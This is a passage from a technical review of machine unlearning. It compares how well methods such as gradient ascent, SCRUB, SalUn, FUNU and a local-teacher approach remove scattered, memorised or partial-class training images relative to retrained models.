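The same problem affects the average retain loss. Cheng and colleagues divide the retain set into samples closely related to the forget set and the rest, because unlearning tends to damage the first group. At a mixing ratio of 0.25, about 1,220 airplanes stay among 45,000 retained images. A model that misclassified all of them would lose only 2.7 percentage points of retain accuracy. The HAMU experiment does not measure accuracy on the remaining airplanes separately, so it could miss this kind of damage.

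Cheng and colleagues distinguish privacy requests, where the aim is usually to imitate retraining, from requests to remove offensive content or social bias, where a developer may want the loss on the forget set to be as high as possible. The HAMU results directly support the view that overlap makes unlearning harder for the second kind of request. For privacy requests, they mainly show that raising the forget loss is a poor way to remove scattered samples.

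### Other measures of overlap

*How Hard Can It Be?* also varies overlap in a language model. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on question-and-answer pairs and then removed 400 of them. In one version, the retain set also contained a paraphrase of each removed pair. The paraphrases raised the average $\kappa$ from 0.00040 to 0.00061. HAMU-Q still improved both losses, but most other methods did poorly even without the paraphrases. The objection about the target applies here too, because a model retrained on the paraphrases would still answer most of the questions correctly.

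*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* varies the data instead of the unlearning request. The researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, trained a ResNet-18 on them and used descent-ascent to remove 10% of the training set. Noisier images have less in common, so their gradients should be less aligned and the model should move away from its original solution more easily. After 250 steps, the average forget loss was 0.18, 0.17 and 1.14 at the low, middle and high noise levels. After 450 steps, it was 2.50, 2.93 and 5.58, with standard deviations between 1.3 and 2.3.

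The trend fits the theory, although the two lower noise levels are hard to tell apart. But noise also makes unseen images harder to classify, so a retrained model would probably also have a higher forget loss at the higher noise levels. The experiment measures only the forget loss, so it does not show whether performance on the retained images dropped less when the overlap was smaller.

Direct measurements of gradient alignment are less consistent. *DualOptim* (2025) reports a low correlation between forget and retain gradients during unlearning. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) concludes that the two gradients are not highly aligned when a ResNet-18 unlearns either a class or random images from ImageNet. Its evidence is that their cosine similarities stay away from zero, which is weak support because unrelated gradients would have a similarity of zero.

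Batch size may explain some of the disagreement. Suppose that the forget set and the retain set have the same average gradient $m$, and that the gradients of single images scatter around it with variance $\sigma^2$. The cosine similarity between two random batches of $B$ images is then roughly

$$\frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{\lVert m \rVert^2 + \sigma^2/B}.$$

In small batches, the scatter dominates and the gradients look almost unrelated, even if the full sets overlap heavily. The similarity is also near zero if the model has converged, because $m$ is then close to zero. The main HAMU experiment uses batches of 5,000 images, the size of the entire forget set, and a model that can still improve. Both choices make alignment easier to detect.

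*Loss is Not Behavior* measures overlap differently, using the matrix that determines how much changes aimed at the forget set affect the outputs on retained data. On MNIST, the overall size of this matrix was 1.32 times as great for whole classes as for random sets. The whole-class forget sets contained about twice as many images, which by itself would make the matrix about 1.4 times as large. After adjusting for this, the overlap is almost the same for both kinds of request. The values are approximations for a small network, but they suggest that the large difference in $\kappa$ between a class and a random set may not appear in every measure of overlap.

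### Entanglement in the model's features

The idea that overlap explains the difficulty of unlearning draws heavily on an earlier experiment in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines an entanglement score using the features that a network computes just before it assigns a label. The numerator is the average squared distance of retained images from the mean of the retain set, plus the average squared distance of forget images from the mean of the forget set. The denominator is half the sum of the squared distances of those two means from the mean of all the training data. The score is high if both sets are widely spread and their means are close together.

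The researchers sorted the training images by distance from the overall mean and took sets of 3,000 from different parts of the list. The most distant images formed the low-entanglement set, and images closer to the mean formed the medium and high sets. They unlearned each set from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and repeated the experiment with other networks and datasets.

To combine forgetting and utility in one number, they introduced a measure called tug-of-war (ToW). Let $\Delta_f$, $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_t$ be the absolute differences between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracies on the forget set, the retain set and the test set, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. Then

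$$\text{ToW} = (1-\Delta_f)(1-\Delta_r)(1-\Delta_t).$$

A score of 1 means all three accuracies match. A model scores 0.8 if its accuracy is off by 20 percentage points on the forget set and matches on the other two sets. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over several runs.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement score | 310 | 1,077 | 1,612 |
| Retrained model's forget accuracy | 95.1% | 94.1% | 77.3% |
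| ToW without unlearning | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| ToW for SCRUB | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| ToW for fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| ToW for SalUn | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| ToW for random relabelling | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

All the scores fall from the low-overlap set to the high-overlap set, and the score for random relabelling falls the most. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues suggest that teaching the model a wrong label for a forgotten image also changes its predictions for nearby retained images, which would lower retain accuracy.

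The detailed results, however, suggest that relabelling scores badly mostly because it forgets too much. On the high set, SalUn's retain accuracy is 99.97%, compared with 91.4% on the low set, but its forget accuracy is 40.7%, nearly 37 points below the retrained model's. Random relabelling does lose some utility on the high set, where its retain accuracy is 91.9% and its test accuracy is 11 points below the retrained model's, but its largest error is also on the forget set, where its accuracy is 31.7%.

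The sharp fall also does not occur in every setting. On CIFAR-100, SalUn's score on the high set is 0.68, almost the same as the untouched model's 0.69. But on Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-18, it is 0.58, well above the untouched model's 0.38.

The score also falls when no unlearning is done, because the forget gap is larger on the high set, where the original model classifies every image correctly and the retrained model gets 77.3% right. Fine-tuning closes 82% of the gap on the high set and 30% on the low set. SCRUB closes 75% on the high set and almost none on the low set, and its test accuracy is within a point of the retrained model's on both sets. By this measure, both methods do better on the more entangled set. A lower tug-of-war score can therefore mean that the original model started further from the target, even if the unlearning worked better.

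Khalil and colleagues cite this experiment to explain why a whole class is easier to forget than random images. The connection is indirect, because Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues chose their forget sets by distance from the centre of the data, not by class. For comparison with those sets, a rough calculation gives a random forget set an entanglement score of a little over four times the number of forgotten images, or about 12,800 for 3,000 images, because the set's mean differs from the overall mean only by chance. The score is only about 2 for one of ten equal classes that form tight, evenly spaced clusters, and about 6 if images vary as much within a class as the class averages vary from one another.

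All three sets are therefore far more entangled than a whole class would be, and much less entangled than a random sample. A score as low as 2 requires the forget set to occupy its own region of feature space. The distant images in the low set almost certainly came from several classes that lie in different directions from the centre, so their average stayed close to it.

The random sample also shows a limit of the score. The retrained model's test accuracy in these experiments is about 84%, so it should classify about 84% of a random forget set correctly. Without any unlearning, the original model would therefore have a tug-of-war score of about 0.84 on the random set, which is better than its 0.76 on the high set, even though the random set is about eight times as entangled. The retrained model's ability to recognise the missing images depends on what they are like, and the high set contains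 more of the unusual images that a model has to memorise. The average memorisation score rises from 0.08 in the low set to 0.39 in the high set, so the experiment varies memorisation along with entanglement.

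## Memorised and typical samples

Most images in a scattered forget set are typical, such as a red car photographed from the side, and a model trained without them still classifies them correctly because it has learned from thousands of similar images. A few are so unusual, or so badly labelled, that a model predicts their labels only if it was trained on them. In a second experiment, *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* sorts the images by memorisation instead of entanglement.

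Zhao and colleagues use a memorisation score that the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman introduced. For training sample $i$, it is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

the probability that a model trained on the full dataset classifies the sample correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained without that one sample. Suppose that a researcher trains 100 models with the red car and 100 without it. If all 100 models that saw the car get it right, and 99 of the others do too, its score is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. For a car half buried in snow, the counts might be 100 and 20, which gives a score of 0.80.

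When the forget set is a single sample, this score is the average forget gap before unlearning. For a larger set, the average score approximates the gap as long as the removed samples do not help the model recognise one another, which is roughly true of a small scattered set but not of a whole class. The red car has a score near zero only because the other cars remain in the training set. If all 5,000 automobiles are removed, the retrained model misclassifies both the red car and the snow-covered one. The distinction between typical and memorised samples therefore matters for scattered removal but largely disappears for whole-class removal.

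### Three forget sets sorted by memorisation

Zhao and colleagues built three forget sets of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images each: the lowest-scoring images, those scoring closest to 0.5 and the highest-scoring images. They unlearned each set from a ResNet-18 and tuned every method separately for each set. The table gives the tug-of-war score, which is 1 when the unlearned model matches the retrained model's accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets.

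| | Low memorisation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model's forget accuracy | 99.7% | 73.6% | 23.4% |
| No unlearning | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| SCRUB | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| SalUn | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Random relabelling | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

Leaving the original model unchanged is almost perfect on the low-memorisation set, where the original and retrained models differ by about nine correct images out of 3,000. On the high-memorisation set, the original model gets every image right, while the retrained model gets fewer than a quarter right. SCRUB and fine-tuning score worse as memorisation rises, even though they change the model's predictions much more. On the high set, SCRUB lowers forget accuracy from 100% to 44.2%, which closes 73% of the gap to the retrained model but leaves accuracy 21 points too high.

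SalUn and random relabelling score best on the high set. Training on wrong labels lowers forget accuracy sharply, which is correct only when the retrained model also does badly. SalUn's forget accuracy ends 18 points too low on the low set and 9 points too high on the high set. A membership attack labels 96% of the low set as unseen after SalUn, compared with 1% after retraining, so the images SalUn was meant to forget stand out. Leaving the original model unchanged would have scored 0.99 on the low set, so none of the SalUn settings Zhao and colleagues tried was gentle enough.

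The reversal may be specific to this experiment. On CIFAR-100 with a larger network, both relabelling methods follow the same trend as the others. SalUn falls from 0.96 on the low set to 0.54 on the high set, and random relabelling falls from 0.77 to 0.41.

The three sets also help to separate the effects of memorisation and overlap. Their entanglement scores are about 21,100, 32,800 and 14,700, all above the rough estimate of 12,800 for a random set of the same size. The low set is more entangled than the high set yet needs almost no unlearning, so strong overlap alone does not put the original model far from the retrained one.

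### Unlearning sorted groups in turn

If different samples need different treatment, one setting for the whole forget set will be a compromise. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose dividing the forget set into groups with similar memorisation scores and unlearning one group at a time. While the method unlearns one group, it treats the groups it has not yet processed as retained data.

They tested this on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 each with low, medium and high scores. Each of the ten classes had at least 250 images in the set. As a control, they divided the same images into three random groups, to check that any benefit came from the sorting and not from working in stages. The table gives the tug-of-war scores.

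| Method | All at once | Three random groups | Three sorted groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| Descent-ascent | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |

Sorting helps all three methods, while random groups make fine-tuning and descent-ascent worse. The original model would score about 0.64 on this forget set, so descent-ascent on random groups achieves nothing. Its forget accuracy is still 99.6%.

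Zhao and colleagues then chose the best treatment for each group. They did nothing to the low group, which was a third of the removal request, and used fine-tuning on the medium group and SalUn on the high group. This combination scored 0.965, the highest in the experiment, but its margin of error overlaps with that of fine-tuning on sorted groups.

In the first stage, SalUn makes the model misclassify too many typical images. Part of its improvement comes from the later stages correcting this. Typical images are easy to relearn from the retained data, which also makes it hard to keep the model's accuracy on them low.

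Results on the test set overstate how much a random request would benefit, because a third of the set consists of the most memorised images in the dataset. The method also depends on having retrained models, since Zhao and colleagues adjusted the settings at each stage to match a retrained model. Calculating the memorisation scores takes even more computation, because it requires many models trained with and without each sample.

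Their faster substitute averages the model's confidence in an image's correct label over all of training. Images that the model learns late have a low average and tend to have a high memorisation score, with a rank correlation of −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100. The substitute takes 17% and 8% of the retraining time to calculate, respectively. Sorting by this measure still raised fine-tuning's score on CIFAR-10 from 0.731 to 0.927, but it lowered SalUn's from 0.859 to 0.737.

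### When typical samples are called the worst case

*MUBox* reaches the opposite conclusion about which samples are easy to unlearn. Li and colleagues removed the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on which the original model had the lowest loss and called this the worst case, because a model can classify such images correctly without having seen them. They called the 1,000 images with the highest loss the best case. The table shows how many percentage points forget accuracy remained above the retrained model's.

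| | Lowest loss ("worst case") | Highest loss ("best case") |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model's forget accuracy | 93.1% | 67.3% |
| No unlearning | 6.9 | 32.7 |
| SCRUB | 6.9 | 31.9 |
| First-order | 6.9 | 20.7 |
| BadTeacher | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| SalUn | 6.9 | 8.6 |

The names are the wrong way round if methods are judged by their distance from the retrained model. Every method in the table ends closer to retraining on the supposed worst case, and so does a model that has unlearned nothing. The names make sense only if success means a visible change. SalUn lowers forget accuracy by 24 points on the high-loss images while keeping test accuracy above 92%, but it doesn't lower forget accuracy at all on the low-loss images.

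Li and colleagues say that a good forget accuracy is close to the retrained model's. By that standard, SSD forgets too much on the low-loss images, where it gets 66.2% right, 27 points below the retrained model. It also loses 11 points of test accuracy. They nevertheless single it out as one of the two best methods on these images.

Looking for visible signs of forgetting can also mislead. Before unlearning, a membership attack based on the spread of the model's predictions labels all the high-loss images as unseen, but after retraining it labels only 60.4% of them that way. By this measure, a method that moved the model closer to the retrained one would appear to make forgetting worse.

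Loss is also a weak guide to memorisation once training has finished. The retrained model gets 93.1% of the lowest-loss images right, barely above its 92.8% on test images, so these images are hardly more typical than a random sample. The corresponding figure for the least memorised images in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was 99.7%. A network that has fitted its training data has almost no loss on many of the images it memorised, so the lowest-loss set probably includes some of them. Average confidence over all of training avoids this problem because it also reflects how long the model took to learn each image.

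### Removing one sample at a time

Groups of 1,000 or 3,000 images can hide differences between individual samples. Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, removed single samples from ResNet-18 models trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They used gradient ascent, descent-ascent, SCRUB and SalUn. They scored each removal by combining the change in the model's confidence in the sample's correct label with how well the model preserved its predictions on test data.

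They examined six possible signs of difficulty and found that four tend to track the score:

- the test performance lost by the time the model changes its prediction for the sample
- the distance that the parameters move
- the number of unlearning steps
- the result of a membership attack on the sample

The link with test performance is close to circular, because preserving test predictions is part of the score. For gradient ascent, the rank correlation between the score and test accuracy after unlearning is above 0.99 on all three datasets. All four signs become available only after someone has tried to remove the sample, so none can be used to predict which requests will be hard, as Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge.

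They argue that these signs do not depend on the unlearning method, but their SalUn results suggest otherwise. On SVHN, samples that require large parameter changes tend to be harder for gradient ascent to unlearn (a correlation of −0.79 with the score) but easier for SalUn (0.36).

The two signs that a developer could measure in advance, a sample's distance from the boundary between classes and its similarity to the retained data, showed no clear link with difficulty. Similarity should have mattered if overlap made every kind of unlearning harder. But Rizwan and colleagues did not compare their results with retrained models. Their experiment measures how hard it is to change a model's prediction for one sample, whereas a model retrained without a typical sample would usually still classify it correctly.

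They also criticise Zhao and colleagues, arguing that averages of features may not capture entanglement and that the strength of memorisation depends on the unlearning method. The first objection is fair, since a few numbers cannot describe how two sets of images overlap. The second is not true of the score defined above, which compares models trained with and without a sample and involves no unlearning.

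### Samples that may need no unlearning

Li, Ye and Hu (2025), in *FUNU*, turn the predictability of typical samples into a way to save time. They argue that if enough similar samples remain in the retain set, removing one more produces almost the same model, so a developer can leave it out of the unlearning process. Their method, FUNU, has three steps:

1. It measures the similarity between samples using the original model's features.
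2. It trains a second model for a single pass through the data. The samples that this model already classifies correctly follow common patterns, and their similarities set two thresholds: how alike two samples must be to count as neighbours, and how many neighbours are enough.
3. It skips every sample in the request that has more than enough neighbours of its own class in the retain set.

For requests of 30 to 100 random samples, an average of 44% of the samples still needed unlearning. The share was higher when the request was half of one class, because many of each sample's neighbours were also being removed. By this measure, removing scattered samples takes less work. When Li, Ye and Hu combined FUNU with SISA, which retrains only the models affected by a deletion, the average unlearning time fell by 24%.

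They also bound the effect of skipping $n$ samples. If each has a retained neighbour with a cosine similarity of at least $\theta$, the divergence between the resulting model's predictions on those samples and the retrained model's is at most

$$n\left[(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)\sqrt{2 - 2\theta} + \delta\right].$$

The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ limit how quickly the two models' outputs change with the features, and $\delta$ is the largest difference between their outputs on retained samples. Closer neighbours make the bound smaller, and more skipped samples make it larger. The proof assumes both models compute the same features as the original, so it ignores any influence a sample has on the features. A deep network may store much of what it memorises in those features.

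In the experiments, skipping was safer on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with the skipped samples still included had a forget accuracy of 79.9%, compared with 79.6% for the retrained model. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 55.4% and 44.3%. The CIFAR-100 models classify about 78% of their retained images correctly. If the original model did as well on the forget set, its gap with the retrained model was about 34 points, and skipping left about a third of that gap. CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many images per class, so a neighbour is less likely to substitute fully for a skipped sample.

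### Why memorised data can also be easier to forget

*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* argues that the more a model memorises, the more easily it forgets. In its analysis, whether descent-ascent moves a model away from its original solution depends on coherence, which measures how far the losses of different samples curve in the same directions. High coherence makes the forget and retain steps cancel each other, as described earlier.

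To connect this with memorisation, the researchers analyse a small two-layer network. Each training sample contains a signal $\mu$ that all samples of its class share, and random noise of its own, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The ratio

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}$$

measures how strong the signal is. When it is low, the network has to memorise the noise in each sample to fit its label. Random noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the samples have little in common and coherence should be low.

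The theorem supports this only loosely. It gives upper limits on two quantities, and the researchers divide one limit by the other to estimate coherence. The estimate for a very strong signal exceeds the one for a very weak signal by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{2\sqrt{C_r C_f}}{C_r + C_f},$$

where $C_r$ and $C_f$ are the weights of the retain set and the forget set in the calculation. This factor is never more than 2, and a ratio of two upper limits does not determine the ratio of the quantities themselves.

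In an experiment with 50 samples, the researchers removed 25 by descent-ascent while varying the signal and the number of dimensions. The forget loss rose most where the network had fitted its training data but did badly on new samples, the usual sign of memorisation. However, a network retrained without the removed samples would presumably also do badly on them, as with the study's noisy CIFAR-10 images, so a high forget loss may be the correct result.

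Most of the disagreement about memorised samples is therefore about the meaning of "easy". A memorised sample needs a large change, but methods can often produce much of it quickly. A typical sample needs almost no change and is hard to change because retained samples support it. Zhao and colleagues' results show both effects. Descent-ascent lowers accuracy on the high-memorisation set from 100% to 48.4%, which is 25 points from the target. It lowers accuracy on the low-memorisation set only to 98.3%, about one point from the target.

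Zhao and colleagues compare memorised and typical images within one dataset, so most of the retained data stays the same, whereas the stability study makes the whole dataset noisier or cleaner, including the retained data. The stability study's results therefore describe models that memorise a lot, and may not apply to a few unusual images in a model that has otherwise learned general patterns.

### Whether scattered removal is the easy case

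These findings suggest an objection to the claim that scattered removal is hard. Most samples in a random forget set are typical, so the original model already behaves much like the retrained one on them. In Zhao and colleagues' setting, the original model starts about 16 points from the retrained model on a random forget set, compared with 100 points on a whole class. If difficulty means the amount of change needed, scattered removal is much easier than removing a whole class.

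This is correct on average, but the 16-point gap is spread unevenly across the images. A random forget set of 3,000 would contain about 200 of the 3,000 most memorised images in the 45,000-image training set. The original model classifies all 200 correctly, while the retrained model would classify only about 47 correctly, judging by its 23.4% accuracy on the high-memorisation set. These 200 images are a fifteenth of the forget set but account for about a third of the gap. Another 200 would come from the 3,000 least memorised images, and on these the two models' totals would differ by less than one image.

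Deletion also makes the most difference to privacy for memorised images. Before unlearning, a membership attack labels 0.2% of Zhao and colleagues' high-memorisation set as unseen, compared with 96.1% after retraining. For the low-memorisation set, the figures are 0% and 1%. Retraining the whole model therefore gives someone whose photograph is typical almost no extra protection from this attack, but it gives a great deal to someone whose photograph is unusual. That person loses the protection if the developer instead accepts an unlearning method because its average result is good.

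An accurate average can even result from errors that cancel. Suppose that the original model classifies all 1,000 images in a forget set correctly, while the retrained model misclassifies 70 memorised ones. A method could make the model misclassify 70 typical images instead and leave the memorised ones untouched. Its forget gap would be zero, but its results would differ from the retrained model's on 140 images, and it would have removed none of the influence that the request was meant to remove. The federated method FedOSD is a milder case, since it matched retraining on average but not on the most memorised images.

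Comparing the original and retrained models' predictions image by image helps only if the comparison focuses on the forget images. Zhao and colleagues report that the two models disagree on 7.3% of predictions in the high-memorisation experiment, a rate they describe as modest. However, the models' accuracies on the 3,000 forget images differ by 77 points, so the models must disagree on at least 77% of those images. The 7.3% figure must therefore include many images outside the forget set.

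A developer cannot safely ignore every image with a low memorisation score either, because each score applies only if all the other images stay in the training data. If a person uploaded two nearly identical photographs of the snow-covered car, each would have a low score as long as the other remained. Deleting both would remove the only examples from which the model could learn to recognise them. FUNU avoids this mistake by searching for neighbours only among the retained samples, so it has to repeat the search for each new request.

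When a whole class is removed, every image in it needs a different prediction, so a forget accuracy of zero means that the model has stopped giving the old label to both memorised and typical images. But if the removed images are scattered across many classes, a forget accuracy that matches the retrained model's does not show which of them the model has forgotten.

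## Whether removing part of one class is easier

If scattered removal is harder because similar images stay in the retain set, removing part of one class should be hard for the same reason. If a developer removes half of CIFAR-100's 500 training images of couches, the 250 that stay closely resemble the ones removed. Half a class therefore lacks the low entanglement that, according to Khalil and colleagues, makes removing a whole class easy.

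### Half of the couches

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich made a ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, unlearn half of its couch training images. The table gives the accuracy of each model, averaged over five runs. Influence unlearning is one of the influence-function methods mentioned earlier. The last row is Dolgova and Stich's own method, which uses a small "local teacher".

| | All retained images | Remaining couches | Removed couches | Test couches |
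|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 99.9% | 99.7% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 68.6% | 31.0% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 70.6% | 32.0% |
| Random relabelling | 94.6% | 88.2% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 94.1% | 95.2% | 79.0% | 58.6% |
| Local teacher | 99.4% | 97.4% | 53.4% | 43.0% |

The retrained model correctly classifies about the same share of the removed couches as of the test couches, as Lemma 1 would predict within a single class. If the original model correctly classified nearly all its training couches, the forget gap started at about 52 points. For a forget set scattered across classes, the gap would have started at about 28 points, because the retrained model's overall test accuracy is 72.1%.

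However, couches are an unusually hard class. Dolgova and Stich repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen classes: oak tree, apple, hamster, road and shark. The retrained model's forget accuracy ranged from 54.9% for sharks to 86.1% for roads and averaged 70.8%. Removing half of a typical class therefore starts about as far from its target as removing scattered images, but the target varies much more between requests.

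The retrained model is 52 points more accurate on the remaining couches than on the removed ones. Gradient ascent lowers accuracy on both halves of the class by about a third, so the model gets worse at recognising couches in general but keeps what it learned from the removed images in particular. Lowering accuracy on the removed couches to 47.4% with gradient ascent would presumably lower it about as much on the couches that should stay.

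The 33-point loss on the remaining couches also reflects how Dolgova and Stich tuned the methods. Without using the retrained model, they chose the setting with the lowest forget accuracy among those that kept accuracy above 70% on the remaining images of the class and above 90% on the whole retain set. Gentler settings do less damage to the remaining images but also forget less, so this rule favors settings that lower accuracy on those images toward the 70% limit. After gradient ascent, accuracy on the remaining images was between 64% and 72% for five of the six classes, and 57% for sharks.

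Influence unlearning was much less predictable. After it, the model still recognised 97% of the removed apples, compared with 79% after retraining, but it recognised almost none of the oak trees in either half.

Removing 90% of the couches is harder still. The retrained model classifies 98.8% of the 50 remaining couches correctly but only 17.2% of the 450 removed ones, so a method has to produce an accuracy difference of more than 80 percentage points between very similar images. Influence unlearning classifies 17.6% of the remaining couches and 19.2% of the removed ones correctly. The local teacher does better, with 75.6% and 11.4%, but still misclassifies about 12 of the 50 remaining couches.

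### How one damaged class disappears in an average

After half of the couches are gone, the retain set has 49,750 images, of which 250 are couches. The change in overall retain accuracy is a weighted average of the changes on couches and on everything else:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac{250}{49{,}750}\,\Delta_{\text{couches}} + \frac{49{,}500}{49{,}750}\,\Delta_{\text{others}}.$$

The 33.1-point loss on the remaining couches under gradient ascent therefore lowers overall retain accuracy by only 0.17 points. Misclassifying all of them would lower it by only half a point. The test set has 100 couches among its 10,000 images, so the 18.6-point loss on test couches lowers test accuracy by 0.19 points. Retraining with a different random seed changes test accuracy by about as much.

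Gradient ascent lowers overall accuracy on the retained images by 1.3 points, or about 650 images. About 83 of these are couches, so most of the losses are in other classes, but gradient ascent affects a far larger share of the couches (33%) than of the other images (about 1%). The losses in other classes are also uneven. Dolgova and Stich grouped the retained images by similarity to the forget set and found that the unlearned model differed most from the retrained model on the most similar images. They call this "localized collateral forgetting".

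Averages can also hide the damage a method does to the samples that remain in a class. In the 90% experiment, influence unlearning and the local teacher have similar average gaps from retraining, 2.9 and 2.7 points, across forget, retain and test accuracy and a membership attack. Yet the local teacher gets more than four times as many of the remaining couches right. After researchers used random relabelling to remove 90% of the nines from the SVHN house numbers, the model kept 99.6% retain accuracy but recognised only 36.3% of the remaining nines.

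### Why the damage stays near the forget set

Dolgova and Stich explain this pattern with simple models that they can solve exactly. For gradient ascent, they use linear regression with many more samples than features and delete a single sample with features $x_f$. The original model makes some error on this sample because the data are noisy. Each ascent step of size $\eta$ multiplies that error by $1 + 2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2$ and moves the weights along $x_f$. The step changes the prediction for a retained sample $x_q$ only as far as $x_q$ points in the same direction, which the dot product $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$ measures. Since the loss is the square of the error, the expected extra loss compared with retraining is

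$$\text{extra loss on } x_q \approx c\,\sigma^2\,\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $c$ depends on the deleted sample, the step size and the number of steps, but not on $x_q$. For features of length 1, a retained sample with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one suffers nine times the extra loss of a sample with a similarity of 0.3. A sample at right angles to the deleted one suffers almost none.

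For random relabelling, they use a two-class linear classifier with at least as many features as samples. Each step gives the forget samples new random labels, so every update is a combination of the forget samples' features. Let $X_F$ be the matrix with one forget sample in each row, and let $z_0$ and $z_T$ be the model's scores for those samples before and after unlearning. Without weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights), the score of a retained sample differs from its score after retraining by exactly

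$$\alpha_q^{\top}(z_T - z_0), \qquad \alpha_q = (X_F X_F^{\top})^{-1}X_F\,x_q.$$

The coefficients $\alpha_q$ describe the projection of $x_q$ onto the span of the forget set, which is the part of $x_q$ that a combination of forget samples can reproduce. Suppose there is one forget sample and a retained sample has a coefficient of 0.8. If relabelling lowers the forget sample's score from 4 to 1, the retained sample's score falls by 2.4.

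Training on the retain set at the same time can repair the retained samples. With the full retain set, negligible weight decay and enough training, their expected scores return to those of the retrained model. An unseen sample may still be affected. If its features are a combination of retained and forgotten ones,

$$x_q = X_R^{\top}v_R + X_F^{\top}v_F,$$

then the retrained model gives some score to the second part, $X_F^{\top}v_F$, while random labels push that score to zero. A new photograph that resembles a removed couch can therefore get the wrong score even when the model classifies every remaining couch correctly.

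The experiments do not show this contrast between retained and unseen images. Across the five randomly chosen classes, random relabelling lost an average of 13.0 points on the class's remaining images and 6.2 points on its test images, although the theory predicts that the remaining images should recover. Training probably stopped too early or used unsuitable settings. In the couch experiment, fine-tuning, which changes no labels, lost 5.8 points of retain accuracy, slightly more than relabelling did. Much of relabelling's overall loss may therefore come from the training settings, although it lost more than twice as many points as fine-tuning on the remaining couches.

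Removing a whole class can also reduce accuracy on similar classes. When Dolgova and Stich removed all the nines from an MNIST model, the digits closest to nine in feature space lost the most accuracy, both under gradient ascent and under relabelling without any retained data.

### Better labels from a local teacher

Random labels fail in this theory because they differ from what a retrained model would predict. The best label for a removed couch would be the retrained model's own prediction, which might be 50% couch, 30% chair and 20% bed. Dolgova and Stich approximate this by retraining a small model on only the relevant part of the data:

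1. They average the original network's features over the removed couches and find the 1,000 retained images most similar to that average.
2. They train a ResNet-8, a much smaller network, on these images with their true labels. This network is the teacher.
3. They use the teacher's predictions for the removed couches as soft labels, which divide the probability among the three likeliest classes.
4. They train the original model on the soft labels together with the retain set.

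The teacher correctly classifies 47.9% of the removed couches, almost the same as the retrained model's 47.4%. The full procedure takes 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining, but it leaves accuracy on test couches 6.6 points too low.

The choice of images matters most. A teacher trained on 1,000 random retained images, of which only about five would be couches, recognises 0.3% of the removed couches. The final model's forget accuracy is then 20.0%, far below the target. Similar images are not enough without a trained teacher. When the researchers took soft labels directly from the labels of the 1,000 nearest images, forget accuracy was 67.1%.

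The teacher also has to learn its own features. A teacher that used the original network's features recognised 98.5% of the removed couches, even though it had not trained on any of them, because the original network had learned those features partly from the removed images.

On SVHN with 90% of the nines removed, AMUN, an adversarial unlearning method, had a smaller average gap than the local teacher (3.4 points compared with 9.8), although the local teacher's results on the nines were closer to those of a retrained model.

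### Removing one kind of fish

To test subclass removal, Cheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes and removed the 500 aquarium fish images from the class "fish". They measured accuracy separately on the 2,000 remaining fish images and the 47,500 images of the other 19 classes. DELETE, one of the methods they tested, uses separate teacher targets for forgetting and retention.

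| | Aquarium fish (removed) | Other fish | Other 19 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 76.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 70.5% | 72.8% | 91.3% |
| SCRUB | 4.5% | 58.7% | 82.7% |
| SalUn | 3.2% | 52.3% | 86.4% |
| DELETE | 0% | 3.6% | 98.4% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 0% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

Gradient ascent again lowers accuracy on removed and retained relatives by nearly the same amount. DELETE erases almost the entire class "fish", yet its average retain accuracy is still

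$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 3.57\% + 47{,}500 \times 98.37\%}{49{,}500} \approx 94.5\%.$$

On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, gradient ascent and DELETE both reduced accuracy to zero on the remaining images of the affected class, while accuracy on the other three classes stayed above 97%.

Cheng and colleagues avoid this by destroying the class and then rebuilding most of it, in the two stages described earlier. The first stage protects only the other 19 classes, and after it the model recognises none of the aquarium fish and 0.1% of the other fish. The second stage restores the other fish. To keep the distribution of losses on the aquarium fish stable, it compares the sorted losses $a_1 \le \dots \le a_N$ on those images before the second stage with the sorted losses $b_1 \le \dots \le b_N$ during it:

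$$W_2^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - b_i)^2.$$

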